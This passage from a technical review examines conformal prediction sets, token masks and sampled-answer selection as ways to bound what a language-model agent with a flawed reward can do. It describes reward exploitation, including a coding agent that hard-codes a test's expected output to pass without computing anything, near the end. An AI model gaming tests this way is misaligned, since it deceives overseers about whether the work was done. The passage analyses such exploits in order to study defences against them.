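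The mask is reasonable for this task. It never removed the right token in the 1,000 questions, although the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 0.3%. It also removes special tokens, including the one that ends a text. This is harmless when the model predicts only the first token of an answer, but an agent writing a whole answer under this mask could never stop.

The choice of temperature is more doubtful. Kotla and Kotla tried five values and chose the one that gave the smallest sets on the calibration data, which they also used to set the threshold. This breaks the coverage guarantee in the same way as choosing between two imitators on the calibration data. With only five candidates and 3,000 calibration questions, it probably lowers coverage by no more than a percentage point or two, and the difference between 89.7% and the target could easily be due to chance.

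The 76.4% coverage in the third row is a bigger problem. Like Kotla and Kotla's 72.3% result at an even lower temperature, it is too far below the target to be chance and probably comes from a calibration error. They conclude that only combining the mask and temperature gives small sets with valid coverage, but a correct calibration might show that temperature alone is enough.

The paper's figures for the tail are also inconsistent. On average, 3,247 tokens had a probability above 0.001%. At least 2,247 of those must rank below the top 1,000, so together they hold at least 2.2% of the probability, yet the paper reports 0.031% for all tokens below that rank. Since the paper attributes the large sets to the tail, somebody should repeat the experiment before designers rely on the reduction from 847 tokens to 4.3.

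The final method also seems to produce empty sets. When the model gave the right token more than half of the probability, coverage was 91.3%. Such a token always ranks first, so under the published rule any set that excludes it must be empty. An agent would need a fallback in about 9% of these cases.

### From tokens to sequences

Prediction sets that contain the next token 99% of the time may still exclude most human texts, because a single missed token excludes the whole text. If each step excludes 1% of the remaining texts, about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) of 100-token texts remain after the last step. For texts of L tokens and an exclusion rate of α per step, the fraction is (1 − α)ᴸ. The same compounding affects sets of permitted actions in driving.

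Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez (2024), in *Conformal Autoregressive Generation*, proved this bound for a version of beam search. Ordinary beam search extends several partial answers at once and keeps a fixed number of the best after each step. Their version keeps every partial answer that scores above a calibrated threshold.

1. Score the first token of each calibration answer, and set the threshold so that a share of about α falls below it.
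2. Drop the calibration answers that fell below the threshold.
3. Score the first two tokens of the remaining answers, set a new threshold in the same way, and continue to the maximum length.
4. For a new question, extend every surviving partial answer by every possible token, and keep the results that pass that step's threshold.

Dropping the failed answers makes the bound possible. If designers calibrated each step separately on all the answers, the misses could fall on different texts, and the general guarantee for 100 steps at α = 0.01 would be zero.

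The team tested the method on sums of numbers with up to seven digits, and on predicting the products of chemical reactions.

| Task | Coverage per step | Guarantee for the whole answer | Measured coverage | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, up to 5 tokens | 99% | 95.1% | 96.1% | 10.4 |
| Sums, up to 5 tokens | 95% | 77.4% | 82.3% | 1.8 |
| Reactions, up to 50 tokens | 99.5% | 77.8% | 80.6% | 47 |
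| Reactions, up to 50 tokens | 99% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 4.1 |

The guarantee held in every row. But each question has only one right answer, so a set of 47 contains at least 46 wrong ones. Deutschmann and colleagues recommend the method mainly for accurate models and short answers. To guarantee 90% for a 100-token text, α would have to be about 0.001 per step, and excluding anything would require at least 949 calibration texts.

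In *COVER* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues try to avoid the exponential decay by calibrating all the steps together. They group tokens whose scores have similar distributions and give each group its own threshold, so that a threshold suited to common tokens doesn't exclude rare ones. They then search for thresholds that let at least 1 − α of the calibration texts pass every step.

The paper's theorem limits the failure rate to α plus error terms summed over every step and group. These terms vanish with enough data, but they can be large. With 100 steps, one group per step, 10,000 calibration texts and a 5% allowance for unrepresentative calibration data, one term alone adds 26 percentage points. The paper includes no experiments, so it isn't clear how the method performs in practice.

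A simpler solution is to score each calibration text by its most unusual token, as designers could do with whole journeys in driving. This guarantees 1 − α coverage for the whole text without extra error terms. However, long human texts often contain a rare name or a typo, so the threshold would probably admit very many tokens.

Low coverage of whole texts may not matter much for an agent that writes ordinary prose. If the mask excludes one word, the agent can usually make the same point with another. Bad tokens that the mask allows are more worrying, because an agent with a flawed reward has many opportunities to use one in a long answer.

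### Sets of whole responses

Prediction sets can also contain complete answers. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) sample answers from a language model one by one. They discard an answer if its quality score is too low or it is too similar to one already in the set. They stop when a confidence score for the whole set passes a threshold, or after 20 samples. They set the thresholds for quality, similarity and confidence using calibration questions and a test of whether an answer is acceptable.

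The set is guaranteed to contain at least one acceptable answer with probability at least 1 − ε, for all but a small share δ of calibration samples. In tests on X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, the average failure rate never exceeded the target.

As with KnowNo, a set that contains a right answer is enough for a person who can recognise it, but not for an agent with a flawed reward. Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time and its samples are independent. Seven samples will include at least one right answer 92% of the time, but on average about five of the seven will be wrong. An agent that picks one of the seven at random is right 30% of the time, the same as if it had sampled once, and an agent whose reward favours confident mistakes will do worse.

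Quach and colleagues offer a second guarantee that is closer to what an agent needs. Their method selects individual sentences from the answers so that, with a chosen probability, every selected sentence is correct. This limits wrong inclusions, as calibrating the permitted set on unacceptable actions does.

The guarantee depends on how correctness is tested. These experiments used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. A sentence counted as correct if it scored at least 0.4 against any sentence in the reference text. "There is edema" scores about 0.86 against "There is no edema", so a dangerous error could count as correct.

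Choosing among whole samples has another advantage that doesn't depend on calibration. An agent that picks from at most K answers sampled from the imitator can't make any answer more than K times as likely, because that answer has to appear among the samples first. If the imitator writes a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, an agent with 20 samples gives one at most once in 500. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator over the whole answer is at most log 20, or 3.0 nats, which is less than a third of the smaller budget in the Mixtral experiment. A calibrated stopping rule weakens this protection when it allows more samples for difficult questions.

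### A ceiling on coverage

A set selected from a model's samples can't include an answer the model never sampled, so its coverage can't exceed the probability that at least one sample is acceptable. Deutschmann and colleagues found the same limit when they used ordinary beam search to predict chemical reactions. A beam of five contained the right product 64% of the time, so a calibrated selection from that beam contained it only 61% of the time.

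Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025) report in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* that GPT-4o-mini found a correct answer within 25 samples for about 85% of mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. No method could therefore guarantee an error rate below about 15% without sometimes abstaining. Conformal Language Modeling abstained on every problem until the researchers raised the target error rate to 20%, partly because its filters sometimes discard correct answers.

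An alternative method predicts how many samples each problem needs and uses conformal prediction to correct that number. If the corrected number exceeds the budget, the system declines that problem and answers the others. Formally, declining counts as returning every possible answer, so an agent should treat it like an infinite threshold and hand the decision to a person.

Two papers from 2026 measure the ceiling on coverage more widely. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest achievable error rate as the share of calibration questions for which none of the samples is acceptable. The experiments used 20 samples per question across five models and six datasets. Coverage generally fell short when the target error rate was below this estimate and met the target when it was above. Drawing more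 samples lowered the estimate, with diminishing returns.

In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) sampled 50 answers per question and grouped them by meaning. The main experiment tested three models on six sets of questions, with a target of 90% coverage. In 16 of the 18 combinations, coverage equalled the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer matched the reference answer. Only two combinations reached the target, and the lowest coverage was 21%, on a set of obscure factual questions.

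Those models had only 4 to 9 billion parameters. The share of questions with a matching sample rose from 61% with an 8-billion-parameter model to 66% with a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The strongest current models would presumably do better, but the ceiling applies to any model. Azizi also trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the samples would contain the answer. Among questions for which the classifier predicted that they would, coverage averaged 74%, compared with 65% overall.

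Token sets don't have this ceiling, because a program can score every token in the vocabulary and can always add more of them until the sets reach the coverage target.

### Token masks in reinforcement learning

Developers already mask tokens while training language models with reinforcement learning, but mainly to keep training stable. They usually generate text with a fast program and compute updates with a more precise one, and the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same model.

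Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* why rare tokens make this mismatch worse. If ε is the largest error in the model's raw scores, the two programs' log-probabilities for a token with probability p differ by at most about 2ε(1 − p). This limit is close to zero for a token the model is nearly sure of and close to 2ε for a rare one. The rare tokens that the fast program chooses also tend to be ones whose probability it overestimates. These errors build up over a long text and can make training collapse.

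Their remedy is to mask any token whose probability is below about 2.3 millionths of the top token's. They apply the mask both when generating text and when computing updates, and report stable training on mathematical reasoning.

This mask has the same form as the one in discrete BCQ, but its cutoff is about 130,000 times lower than the usual 0.3. More importantly, it is computed from the policy being trained rather than from a frozen imitator. Suppose a way of exploiting the reward begins with a token that is a thousandth as probable as the top one. The mask allows that token, so training can reinforce it, and it may become the policy's most probable token. If the mask were computed from a frozen imitator with a cutoff of one in a hundred, it would block the token in the same context throughout training.

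Top-p sampling causes a related mismatch. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and p is 0.85. The sampler drops the third token and rescales the others to 0.67 and 0.33, while an unmasked update still uses 0.6 and 0.3. For either remaining token, the ratio of the unmasked probability to the sampling probability is 0.9. Over 100 such steps, the ratio for the whole text would be about 0.00003.

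*Stale but Stable* (2026) describes a fix, used for the model MAI-Thinking-1, that saves the sampler's mask and applies it again during the update. The paper's own experiments turn truncation off instead. *Sampler Replay* (2026) describes DeepSeek's Keep Sampling Mask technique in similar terms. Reusing the mask is the language model counterpart of using the same permitted set to act and to update the Q-values, so part of what a hard-set agent needs already exists.

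These experiments are not evidence that masks prevent reward exploitation. Li and colleagues reward correct answers and check whether training stays stable, but they don't test what a masked agent does when the reward is wrong. The replayed masks likewise correct a mismatch between sampling and training. The comparison proposed above, with a frozen imitator and a flawed reward, would also test whether masks prevent reward exploitation in language models. The mask would take more compute than a KL penalty, because the imitator would have to run at every step of generation instead of scoring the finished text.

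Even a frozen token mask would miss many exploits. Suppose a coding agent earns its reward by passing a test that expects 120 when the input is 5. It could write a program that checks whether the input is 5 and returns 120 without calculating anything. Every token would look ordinary, so the mask would not block any of them. Choosing among whole programs would offer more protection. If the imitator writes such a program once in 1,000 attempts, an agent that picks from 20 of the imitator's samples would submit one at most once in 50 attempts.
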